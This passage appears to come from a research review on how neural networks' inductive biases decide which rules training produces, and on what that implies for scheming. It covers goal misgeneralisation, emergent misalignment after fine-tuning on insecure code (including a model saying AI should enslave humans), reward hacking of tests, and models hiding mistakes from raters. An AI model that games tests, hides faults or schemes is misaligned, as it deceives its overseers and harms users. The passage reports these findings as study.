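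De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a version of this for very wide networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. They calculated how many bits must change to move a string into the other class. With the best choice of bits, it takes at least √(n ÷ (2π ln n)) changes on average. With bits chosen at random, the number grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in their simulations. For a string of 1,000 bits, that means at least about five well-chosen changes or about 330 random ones. If every possible function were equally likely to be picked, the figures would be one and two.

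A function can have a short description and still be unlikely to come from random weights. A program that checks whether a string contains an odd number of ones is very short, but changing any single bit changes its answer. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing this function shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer. This fits Galanti's finding that networks trained by gradient descent did no better than chance on the same task.

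People who argue about whether schemers are simpler than other models therefore need to say which kind of simplicity they mean. Random weights might almost never produce a goal that takes few words to state in English. The theorem also somewhat supports Belrose and Pope's suggestion that networks are biased against changing their behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign. But it concerns untrained networks, and training can overcome this bias when the data require it. Language models learn, for example, that the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

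### Whether training finds the same functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared drawing a network's weights at random with training it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One task was to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained the same network a million times on the same 10,000 images, from different random starting weights, and each time recorded its answers on 100 new images. They counted each possible list of 100 answers as a separate function, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions.

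They also needed to know how often each function would appear among random networks that fit the training images. Guess and Check could estimate this, but drawing weights until a network got 10,000 images right would take far too long. They instead used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that gives the same distribution of functions as a random network with infinitely wide layers. They call this Bayesian sampling because it starts with a probability for each function and rules out those that contradict the data.

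The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for Bayesian sampling. SGD got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, and Bayesian sampling 1.61%. Only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible lists has three or fewer mistakes, so both methods concentrated on the same tiny fraction of them. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on several other tasks, including sorting film reviews and pictures of clothes. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias.

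This is good evidence about what training usually does on such tasks, but weaker evidence about rare outcomes, since a function that turned up in one training run in ten million would probably not have appeared in the sample. The infinitely wide model may also differ from real networks. Mingard and colleagues cite another team that found larger differences when it sampled networks of ordinary width.

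### Weakening the preference for simple functions

Simple functions could be common and generalise well without one fact explaining the other. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the connection in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by changing the strength of the simplicity bias. They replaced ReLU with tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In deep tanh networks, drawing the weights from a wider bell curve makes complicated functions more common.

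Researchers trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the networks generalised well on simple targets. With a standard deviation of 8, they generalised much worse on those targets, although they still fit all the training data. Both did badly on very complicated targets.

The bias was weaker at a standard deviation of 8, but the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough to make a random network likely to be simple, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complicated. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, by a factor of 2^0.9 per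 bit, functions with 100 extra bits of complexity are together about 1,000 times as likely as the simple ones.

The equation for schemers in the section on counting arguments also multiplies a ratio of counts by a ratio of average probabilities. In these experiments, the researchers could estimate both ratios, and a modest change in how fast probability falls with complexity changed which kind of function was more likely.

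Mingard and colleagues also used the random-draw probabilities to predict how complicated a function SGD would find. The predictions were close for both kinds of network, across several targets and training set sizes. Widening the distribution of starting weights also made generalisation worse on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Starting weights affect both which functions are common and how gradient descent proceeds, so this experiment doesn't completely isolate the simplicity bias. But the accurate predictions make that bias the most likely explanation.

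They claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. If so, predictions of a language model's behaviour based on random draws would miss the effect of those biases.

### The volume hypothesis

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions fill more of the weight space that fits the data than bad ones do. They compared solutions from Guess and Check and SGD on small image tasks, at similar values of the loss and after adjusting for the scale of the weights. They found similar accuracy on new images and concluded that SGD's own bias was a secondary effect.

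Guess and Check is practical only with very few training examples. If a network's answers on a two-class task were like coin flips, it would get all 16 of 16 examples right about once in 65,000 draws, and all 32 of 32 about once in 4 billion.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, instead of scaling them to suit the network, as is standard. The large weights produced such large outputs that as soon as a network got every training image right, its loss was close to zero and the gradient was too small to improve the network much further.

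Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method, using 16 training images to distinguish 0s from 7s. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. This change didn't affect Guess and Check, because multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network predicts.

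Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already classified every training image correctly. SGD improved the accuracy of almost all of them on new images. It kept lowering the loss when no training mistakes were left, and it tended to find networks with the boundary between the classes further from the images. Peleg and Hein conclude that networks this accurate on new images fill only a small part of the weight space that fits the training data. This contradicts the volume hypothesis, at least for training sets of up to 32 images.

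Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD but made little difference to Guess and Check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse and left SGD either worse or no better, so they attribute that harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do well with more data. (In the matrix factorisation theorem, depth helped random draws because the correct table was of the kind that depth favours.)

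Yang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using much larger training sets. As Pakman and colleagues describe it, they adapted methods for simulating molecules to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and performance on new data. In many of their models, the most common kind of low-loss network performed about as well as, or better than, one trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, however, it performed worse than the SGD-trained network once the networks were wide enough.

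### From 30 training images to 600

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the two teams disagreed because they had used different amounts of data, so they studied training sets of intermediate size. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 so that the possible networks could be counted. Their base network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible settings. They wanted to know how many of these settings classify every training image correctly, and how many of those reach each level of accuracy on new images.

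Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, sorts settings into bins by accuracy on the training images and on new images, and keeps a running estimate of the number of settings in each bin. It takes a random walk through the settings:

1. Flip a few weights at random and find which bin the new setting belongs to.
2. Move there if that bin's estimated size is no larger than the current bin's. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the current bin's estimate divided by the new bin's.
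3. Raise the estimate for whichever bin the walk is now in.

Each visit makes a return to the same bin less likely, so the walk eventually spends about equal time in all the bins, including ones that random draws would almost never reach. The researchers then reduce the increases in the third step and repeat the process until the increases are negligible. The final estimates are proportional to the true sizes of the bins. The longest run took 645 hours.

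These results are for the base network on MNIST with all ten digits, where guessing would get 10%. The second column gives the most common accuracy on new images among weight settings that fit all the training data.

| Training images | Random solutions | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

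SGD's accuracy lead over random solutions fell from 27.4 percentage points with 30 images to 6.7 with 600. The random solutions' accuracies also clustered more tightly around the most common value. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

The trend was not uniform. They tested three networks on both MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures, and in three of the six combinations SGD's lead was slightly larger with 600 images than with 300. Random solutions still did worse than SGD's in every case. Wider networks also had better random solutions, which Peleg and Hein had generally not found.

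The trend also depends on how one measures the lead. The gap in accuracy must shrink as both methods approach 100%, but the ratio of their mistakes need not. Random solutions made 1.6 times as many mistakes as SGD with 30 images, and this ratio fell to 1.4 with 600. Compared with gradient descent on all the images at once, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. The experiment gives strong evidence that random solutions improve with data, but weaker evidence that gradient descent loses its advantage.

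In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) have since proved that random solutions improve with more data in deep networks with continuous weights, provided a smaller network could do the task. How closely random solutions match trained ones in large networks is still unknown. Even 600 images is a tiny training set by current standards, and gradient descent needs a workaround to train networks with binary weights, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary networks.

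### The space around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in the region around a trained language model's weights where the model behaves almost identically. They call this probability the local volume. To estimate it, they started at the trained weights and measured how far they could move in many random directions before the model's predictions changed by more than a small fixed amount.

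For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, they put the chance at about one in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. The estimate covers only one region around one model. Other regions contain equally good models, including copies of the same model with its hidden units in a different order, so the chance of drawing some model as good as Pythia is higher, though the estimate doesn't show by how much. The 1.2 billion bits are therefore not the optimisation power of the training run, which depends on how many settings are at least as good as the result.

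The figure for the single region is also uncertain. Such a region can extend much further in a few directions than in the rest, and random directions mostly miss the long ones. A simple estimate is therefore likely to be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling the long directions more often, using information stored by the training algorithm, but they say it is unclear how accurate their estimates are.

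Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in the normal way and "poisoned" another by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new ones and had a smaller local volume. Its volume was smaller whether they used their improved method or the simple one. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the extra objective slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, as it overfitted.

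Small differences in shape can produce huge differences in volume. In 3.4 million dimensions, a region that is 1% narrower in every direction is smaller by a factor of about 10^14,800. Two solutions whose regions look similar near their centres can therefore have very different chances of being drawn at random.

### Bad solutions close to good ones

The poisoning method comes from a 2020 paper by Huang, Goldstein and colleagues. They used it to make the overfitted classifiers, close in weight space to a good one, that Belrose and Pope cited. In 2017, Wu and colleagues had used a similar method to raise a standard network's error on new data from a few per cent to almost 100%.

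Huang and colleagues suggested that ordinary training avoids the bad solutions because they fill so little of weight space, and Scherlis and Belrose's measurements support this. The reason isn't that the solutions are far away or that the network can't represent them. Gradient descent reached them once the researchers added a term to the loss that favoured them.

Training can be likely to produce a behaviour that is extremely rare among random networks if the score rewards it. Suppose developers train a model on human ratings, and the raters give higher marks when the model hides its mistakes. Experiments with random weights might show that very few networks hide mistakes, but they wouldn't show whether this training would produce one that does. Such experiments are most informative about behaviours that the score neither rewards nor punishes, because inductive bias then determines which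 behaviour training produces.

### Measuring volumes for goals

Scheming could be a behaviour of this kind if schemers and other models earned the same score. The experiments so far haven't measured scheming. They tested small networks on simple tasks, and mostly measured accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, where a schemer would also try to do well. To compare the volumes of schemers and non-schemers, researchers would need networks capable of scheming and a test that could distinguish them. Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume will help to detect scheming and other hidden behaviour, but so far they have shown only that it can single out a network that generalises badly on images.

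Researchers would also need to know how closely the chance that training finds a solution matches that solution's volume. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not draw solutions in exact proportion to their volume and their fit to the data. They find it more plausible that the proportion holds between separate low-loss regions, but not within each one.

These experiments are also harder to apply to language models, because only pretraining starts from random weights. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a pretrained model, so their results depend on which solutions are easy to reach from there. Those may be quite different from the solutions that are common across all of weight space.

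## Training experiments where several rules fit the data

Researchers can see more directly which solutions training produces by training a model on data built so that two rules fit it equally well, then testing the model on inputs where the rules give different answers.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and scores only by getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points. In training the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

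This is called goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that simply got stuck would also have missed the coin, but an incompetent agent can do less harm than a capable one pursuing the wrong goal.

A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily a test can hide the problem. Its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected most of its coins by accident. It got the coin in 59% of test levels, which looks like partial success, but a program that chose randomly between three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%.

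The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of each level rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. The agent carried on through it in all 114 tests. A second network in the system, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. So one training run produced two unintended rules in two parts of the same system.

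Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to pick up an unintended rule when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it uses simpler features or because it gives the agent more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. There were more chests than keys in training. When the agent was later given more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

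In a maze game, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The experiment is similar to Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical mazes with red doors. Nobody could have predicted from the words "yellow" and "line" whether the agent would follow the color or the shape.

### Moving the coin

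The same experiments show that a little data can change the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level went on to collect them anywhere.

This result is hard to explain if you predict behaviour by counting rules. Countless rules fit a training set with a few displaced coins but do something bizarre elsewhere, yet the agent learned roughly the rule people wanted. The correction did require someone to notice which two rules the original data failed to distinguish. CoinRun's designers had already varied its levels to encourage good generalisation, but the coin was always by the right-hand wall.

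Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner was now less accurate than going to the cheese, which was not always there.

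Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a mathematical reason why this can happen. For a learner that weighs solutions by Bayes' rule, each solution has an approximate cost, and the solution with the lowest cost is the most probable:

cost = n × loss + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, the loss is the average per example, and λ measures the solution's complexity. Solutions that occupy broader regions of weight space have a lower λ. Suppose the intended rule's loss is 0.01 lower than a shortcut's, but its λ is 10 higher. The shortcut is then more probable until 0.01 × n exceeds 10 × ln n, at about 9,100 examples. The formula isn't a theorem about gradient descent, so it can't give the threshold for a real training run. It does explain why training may not produce the intended rule even when that rule has the lower loss.

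More varied data can help even if the shortcut still works throughout training. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on prompts in which particular tokens always played particular roles. A model could learn the general rule or memorise which token went with which role. The test prompts reversed the roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those trained with a larger vocabulary succeeded, probably because a larger vocabulary means more associations to memorise, while the rule stays the same.

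Developers can also remove the information that a shortcut uses. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that see all their earlier working with models that solve each subtask in isolation. A model that sees everything can represent the correct rule, but simplicity bias can lead it to rely on irrelevant text from outside the subtask. A model that solves each subtask in isolation can't use this shortcut, because it doesn't see that text.

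### Equal scores, different models

The CoinRun agents learned the same unintended rule in repeated training runs, but in other cases the result depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave quite differently on data from other sources.

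One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting guess for D.

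They found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The copies got an average of 75.9% of ordinary test images right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images didn't predict its score on pixelated ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, was more accurate, but its copies also varied much more on some kinds of distorted image than on ordinary ones.

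D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of a system based on BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions did about equally well on the standard test. For each version, the researchers then measured the correlation between how strongly it associated occupations with women and the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender far more than others.

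If random seeds decide which rule a model learns, developers can train several copies and keep one that passes a further test, provided they think of the right test. Choosing among copies doesn't work when the shortcut improves the training score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so any copy that ignored them would probably have scored worse. To prevent this shortcut, developers would need pictures without the ink.

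### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Several rules also fit the data when a language model is fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. Both "write insecure code" and "do harm" fit these examples.

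The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions before fine-tuning. The rate after fine-tuning was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

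Their controls help identify the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The answers in the two insecure-code datasets were identical, and only the apparent reason for them differed. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express.

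The effect doesn't depend on safety training, because it also appeared in a model that had only been through pretraining. This suggests that models learn the connection between different kinds of harm from human writing, although the pretrained model answered every question in code, which made its answers harder to classify. With better datasets, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. Experts surveyed before the original discovery was published had not expected the effect.

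Good data can prevent or weaken the effect, though more seems to be needed than the 2% of levels that helped in CoinRun. Betley and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. Further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment.

Some of the harm may come from fine-tuning itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, possibly because almost any further training can overwrite part of a model's earlier safety training. Without a control like the upvoted answers, researchers could attribute too much of the misalignment to the content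 of the bad examples.

### Why the general rule beats the narrow one

A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could learn a narrow rule, to give bad advice only about money, or a general rule that extends to other subjects. In a 2026 comparison, Soligo and colleagues forced a model to learn a narrow rule of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general rule was much easier to reach, judged by measures of efficiency and stability.

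Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell to see whether any schedule would lead to a narrower rule. Such a rule would have fitted the advice equally well while producing better behaviour elsewhere, but no run showed this to any meaningful degree. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that the preference for the general rule doesn't depend on fine details of the search.

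"Do harm when the subject is money" seems more complicated than "do harm" because it has an extra condition. But a pretrained model can already produce many kinds of harmful text, so making all of it more likely may require a smaller change to the weights than making it more likely for only one subject. If so, the relevant kind of simplicity also depends on how much the pretrained model's weights have to change.

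In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues got models to learn the narrow rule by changing the training data. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for testing. The models still wrote insecure code, but almost all of the broad misalignment disappeared. The same instruction worked for two other datasets, one of cheating on tasks and one of odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

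They explain this with a simpler case. A model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters learns both habits. If every training example comes with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English without it, often in capitals. The instruction already makes Spanish likely during training, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. A Spanish word to which the model gives a probability of 1% adds 6.6 bits to the loss. If the instruction raises the probability to 90%, the word adds only 0.15 bits, which leaves little loss for training to reduce.

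Two further tests by Tan and colleagues support the explanation. In one, an instruction that mentioned writing code, but not the flaws in it, did nothing to prevent misalignment. In the other, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. A model's existing knowledge therefore affects which rule it learns from new data.

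Some instructions, including "You write insecure code", could still bring out the broad misalignment during testing, and Tan and colleagues can't fully explain why. So a model that behaves well under ordinary instructions may have learned to behave badly under others.

### When training rewards a hack

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as writing code that detects a test instead of solving the problem. If training rewards this, a model might learn a trick for passing tests or a general habit of cheating. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rewarding hacks in reinforcement learning can produce broad misalignment too, and that changing the instructions altered how the hacking generalised.

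Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this kind of change in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from supplied answers. They trained Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, on coding problems in which every answer was a hack. Each request included one test, and the answer just returned the value that test expected. In some runs, they added an instruction to the request, such as to write code that works only on the provided test. After training, they removed the instruction and checked the model's code against both the test in the request and two hidden tests.

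The models trained with these instructions wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than the model trained without them. For two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than before fine-tuning, even though every fine-tuning example was a hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well. The training answers were the same in every run, so the request determined whether a hack was an example of cheating or of doing as asked.

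Wichers and colleagues could partly predict which instructions would work, because the more an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the Qwen model didn't follow the instructions at all before training, so there was no correlation to measure. Small changes of wording could also matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

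In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model generates the answers it is trained on, so if it is instructed to hack, it may do so more often and get more practice at it. Wichers and colleagues propose generating answers with the ordinary request and adding the instruction only when updating the weights, but they leave testing this to later work.

### Predicting the rule before training

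Several studies from 2026 try to predict which rule will win, which is harder than explaining the result afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. They grouped similar prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate.

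Li and colleagues also rewrote the same harmful content in different formats. Examples written as code caused about half as much misalignment as examples written as advice, which more closely resembled the test questions. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation to similar prompts, rather than the switch to an evil character that other researchers have proposed. When a model was told to act as an evil character, its misalignment did not depend on how closely the test questions resembled the training examples. However, Tan and colleagues used one instruction about being evil to prevent misalignment from three quite different datasets, which suggests that the datasets have something general in common. Both results would make sense if fine-tuning strengthens a broad tendency that shows most on prompts like the training examples.

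Written descriptions of the intended behaviour are a poor guide to how training will generalise. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values from Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models and measured how training on each value changed the model's adherence to the others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted the effect, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the model's activations as it applied the two values predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation for this type of comparison was about 0.89, so most of the pattern remained unexplained.

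*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting unintended behaviours that aren't visible in the training data. In one test, fine-tuning raised the rate of such a behaviour to 63.4%. The method predicted a sharp rise, but only to 23.2%. Checking the data for keywords or related meanings predicted no risk.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, the broadest test so far, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. Leading language models did badly when asked directly. On a set of questions where guessing would score 50%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8%. Models asked to predict the effects of their own fine-tuning did worse than chance.

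Chen and colleagues got 69.7% by splitting the task between a language model and a simple formula. The language model examined the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. The formula combined these ratings with how common the fault was in other training runs and how often the model being trained already showed it. They tested this method on new datasets and on stronger models than those used to fit the formula. The dataset mattered more than either the model or the type of fault, so developers have some chance of finding problems by examining data before they train on it.

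The forecaster learned from faults that showed up in multiple-choice tests, so it had no examples of faults that a model had successfully hidden. Its practical benefit is uncertain even for visible faults. When Chen and colleagues used its signals to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset of conversations, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice tests but improved little in open-ended conversations.

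## What inspection of trained networks finds

Researchers look at a trained network's weights and activations to find out which of several possible methods it uses. They have worked out almost completely how a few small networks operate. In larger networks, they have found parts of the mechanism, some of which use information about future moves or words.

### Addition on a circle

One of the best-understood cases is a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. In a standard version of the experiment, researchers train it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and hold back the rest. The network soon gets every training pair right but does no better than chance on the others, so it has presumably memorised the answers. If training continues, its accuracy on the held-back pairs jumps to nearly 100% within a few thousand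 steps. Power and colleagues reported this kind of late generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes:

1. It places each number on a circle, with the number a at an angle of 2πka/113. The whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the cosines and sines of the two numbers, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together.
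3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.

The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because 150 and 37 are at the same point on the circle. But with k = 1, the neighbouring answers 36 and 38 score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k. If it used 1 and 40, the correct answer would score 2 and its neighbours 0.39, though answers three away would still score 1.91. Using more values of k widens the gap between the correct answer and the others.

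Researchers can find each of these steps in the weights and check its role by removing it. The circles are absent while the network is memorising and form around the time it begins to generalise.

Both methods fit the training pairs, so the errors on those pairs hardly distinguish them. The network switched because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often add during training. This is an unusually clear case of a bias determining which of two programs a network ends up with when both fit the data equally well. But the researchers added this bias deliberately, and it is unclear how much of the explanation applies to larger networks and less tidy tasks.

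### Deep learning as program synthesis

Program synthesis means searching automatically for a program that fits a set of examples. Some researchers think deep learning is a tractable form of it. They hypothesize that gradient descent tends to find compact programs built from small, reusable parts, without the impossible amount of computation that Solomonoff induction would need.

The most direct evidence comes from cases like InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced how it recognises cars. The network combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which combine detectors for simpler shapes and edges. The same edge detectors help it recognise faces and buildings.

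Supporters also cite indirect evidence. A network would need more neurons than there are atoms in the universe to approximate an arbitrary function of a million pixels. But a fairly small network can compute any function that a small circuit of logic gates can. Networks of practical size can therefore succeed only if real tasks have some special structure, and one plausible candidate is that small programs can compute them. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that a network which generalised well from correctly labelled images could also memorise the same images with random labels. This is what one would expect if training finds a short program when one exists and otherwise produces something like a lookup table.

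A simplicity bias over functions, of the kind Valle Pérez and colleagues measured, would also explain the random-label result without assuming that networks learn programs. The case for programs in particular depends mostly on inspection, and complete explanations like the one for addition are rare. In one counterexample, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of separate rules of thumb instead of one general method.

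Defenders of the hypothesis reply that researchers may be using current tools to look at the wrong level. When Jonas and Kording used neuroscience methods to study a simulated microprocessor running old Atari games, they couldn't work out how it processed information, even though it was running programs. This is a fair reason not to conclude much from a failed search for structure, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

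The hypothesis leaves two large gaps. The first is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of which program a set of weights contains. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so if we slowly changed the weights of a memorising network into those of the network with circles, there would be no obvious point at which one program became the other. The second is that nobody has explained how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope, finds good programs so quickly when the known general methods of program search take exponential time.

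Even if both gaps were filled, we would still need to know which program training finds when several short ones, such as "get the coin" and "go right", fit the training data.

### Why training might produce an inner search

A compact program might itself perform a search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network trained to find its way through a single long maze. Storing every turn would take much more information than storing a general method for finding paths. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a network that could solve any maze, even though it had seen only one.

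Their other argument concerns where the optimisation takes place. Training can tune a network's responses to each kind of situation in advance, or it can build a search that works out a response when the situation arises. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Training can supply P bits of optimisation in total, and building a search that contributes x bits to each decision costs f(x) of them. The optimisation available in each situation is then:

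(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose training can supply 10,000 bits, and a search that contributes 20 bits to each decision takes 2,000 bits to build. With 50 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives 200 bits for each, and building the search reduces this to 180. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 bits for each, and building the search raises this to 28. The search is worth building when there are more than 100 kinds of situation.

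Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its least realistic assumption is that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. If a few rules of thumb work in thousands of situations, training doesn't have to divide its effort among nearly as many cases, and search has less of an advantage.

They also list conditions that make an inner search more or less likely. A network with memory has more time to search. One that predicts people may need to represent how people plan, and might use the same mechanism to make its own plans. A penalty on computing time favours ready-made responses. Gradient descent needs a path of gradual improvements, so it may fail to reach a search algorithm if a partly formed one is no use.

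### What a search costs to run

Critics of the compactness argument say that it confuses the length of a program with the amount of computation needed to run it. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it is in order, but with ten different items this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A network has a fixed number of layers, so any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better rules of thumb. Gradient descent favours weights that perform best within that limit, and may do little to favour programs that are short but slow.

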